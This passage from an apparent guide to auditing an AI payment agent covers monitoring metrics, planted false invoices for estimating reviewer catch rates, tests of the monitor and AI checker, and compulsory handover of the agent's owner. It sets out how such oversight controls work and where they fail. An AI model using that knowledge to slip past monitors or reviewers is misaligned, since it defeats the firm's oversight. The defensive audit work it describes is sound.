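| Alerts closed on the owner's word | The share of closed alerts with no outside record attached | It rises above zero | The monitor made the call but forgot to record it |
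| People who control both sides | The number of people who can change both the agent and something that checks it | It rises above zero | The firm is very small and an outsider reviews the work |

The refusal rate is the hardest to interpret. The approver reads about 800 large payments a month, and 8 are wrong. If she catches 90% of them, she refuses about 7. Chance alone would reduce that to 2 or fewer in only about one month in 40, so if she refuses only 2, she is probably reading less carefully or the agent has improved. The monitor can tell which by counting the wrong payments found after approval. If there are fewer of those too, the agent has probably improved, but if there are more, the approver is missing more.

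Whenever someone changes jobs, the auditor should recount how many people control both sides. This number can rise from zero to one in an afternoon, while the other figures usually change slowly.

She should also check that every control ran. When a report stops arriving, as happened at UBS, the monitor sees no problems, just as in a good month. The payment system can send a daily message even when it finds nothing, so that a missing message serves as an alert.

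None of these figures should become a target. An approver told to spend ten minutes on each payment can meet the target by leaving it open while doing something else, and one told to refuse 1% can reject a few valid invoices at the end of the month. The figures are most useful for choosing which controls to test directly.

### Planted errors

Planting a few false invoices a month can expose a very careless reviewer, but estimating her catch rate takes more. If she catches a fraction *r* of false invoices, and each catch is independent of the others, her chance of catching all *n* planted ones is *r*ⁿ. With 29 planted invoices, a reviewer who catches 90% has a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of catching them all, and a worse reviewer has a lower chance. If she catches all 29, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that her catch rate exceeds 90%.

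| Catch rate to show with 95% confidence | Planted errors needed if she misses none |
|---|---|
| More than 80% | 14 |
| More than 90% | 29 |
| More than 95% | 59 |
| More than 99% | 299 |

A single miss doesn't prove that she is below 90%, but she would then have to catch 45 of 46 errors to give the same confidence. The firm should decide in advance how many errors to use. If it keeps adding errors until the result looks good, it will pass some reviewers who should fail.

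The planted errors must resemble real ones. If all 29 are duplicate invoices, the test doesn't measure whether a reviewer catches forged letters with new bank details. A reviewer who catches every duplicate and no forged letters would score 100%, but if real errors are split evenly between the two, she would catch only half of them. The auditor can copy wrong payments that got through review in the past, changing the names and amounts, and add frauds that other firms have reported. The test will still leave out kinds of error that nobody has discovered.

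Planting 29 errors at two a week takes over 14 weeks, and a reviewer who was careful in the first month may be careless by the last. Planting them all in one day would give a faster answer, but she would quickly notice something unusual. Even two a week would double the number of wrong payments in her queue, since about two of the 200 large payments she reads each week are already wrong. The extra errors may keep her more alert than usual, which is good for the firm but would make the test somewhat overstate how well she normally reviews payments.

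The auditor should keep the list of planted errors away from the reviewer, the owner and the agent. Staff should know that such tests happen but not when. If a firm punishes every miss, its reviewers will reject anything slightly unusual, so after a poor result it should first check their workload and the information on their screens.

The auditor can test the monitor in the same way. The auditor triggers a false alert and asks the agent's owner to give a plausible but wrong explanation. If the monitor closes the alert without checking with the supplier or another outside record, she has failed as UBS's operations staff did. Testing the AI checker this way takes much less work, because it can read 299 false invoices in one run.

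### Compulsory leave and handing over the agent

Planted errors test whether a reviewer notices a problem, but someone hiding one can often keep it from reaching the reviewer. Banks have an older method for detecting this kind of concealment. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), revised slightly in October 2025, calls for employees in sensitive positions to spend at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties. The stated reason is that most frauds require the wrongdoer's continual presence. A trader who must replace a false trade every few days, as Kerviel did, can't do so while locked out.

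The Federal Reserve adds conditions that make the absence a real test. The employee must have no electronic access to the work, a condition Allfirst ignored. Another employee must do the daily work, because leaving it until the absent employee returns exposes nothing. The absence must also last long enough for all pending transactions to clear.

With an agent, its owner and builder need to step aside. The firm can suspend their access for a period each year and give their jobs to colleagues. The substitute owner receives the suppliers' complaints, answers the monitor's questions and explains every open exception. He should report any exception he can't explain without calling the usual owner.

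A two-week handover may be too short. If suppliers give 30 days' credit and send monthly statements, a false invoice could arrive before the handover and go unquestioned until after it ends. A handover of five or six weeks would cover a full cycle. The firm should vary the dates from year to year, since an owner who knows them far in advance can hide problems beforehand.

During a handover, the substitute will work more slowly and may make mistakes, so he should not change the agent's instructions or limits except in an emergency, and then only with the usual approvals. A handover can also leave a gap in supervision. UBS's auditors found in June 2010 that desk supervisors had no effective procedure for delegating their duties when they were away. Before the handover begins, the monitor should send the substitute a test alert and wait for a reply.

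A newcomer may also accept the practices he finds. Vaughan observes that newcomers who object to a practice often give in when colleagues explain that this is how they do things. The substitute should therefore spend his first two days writing down everything that looks odd, before anyone explains it to him, and send the list to the auditor.
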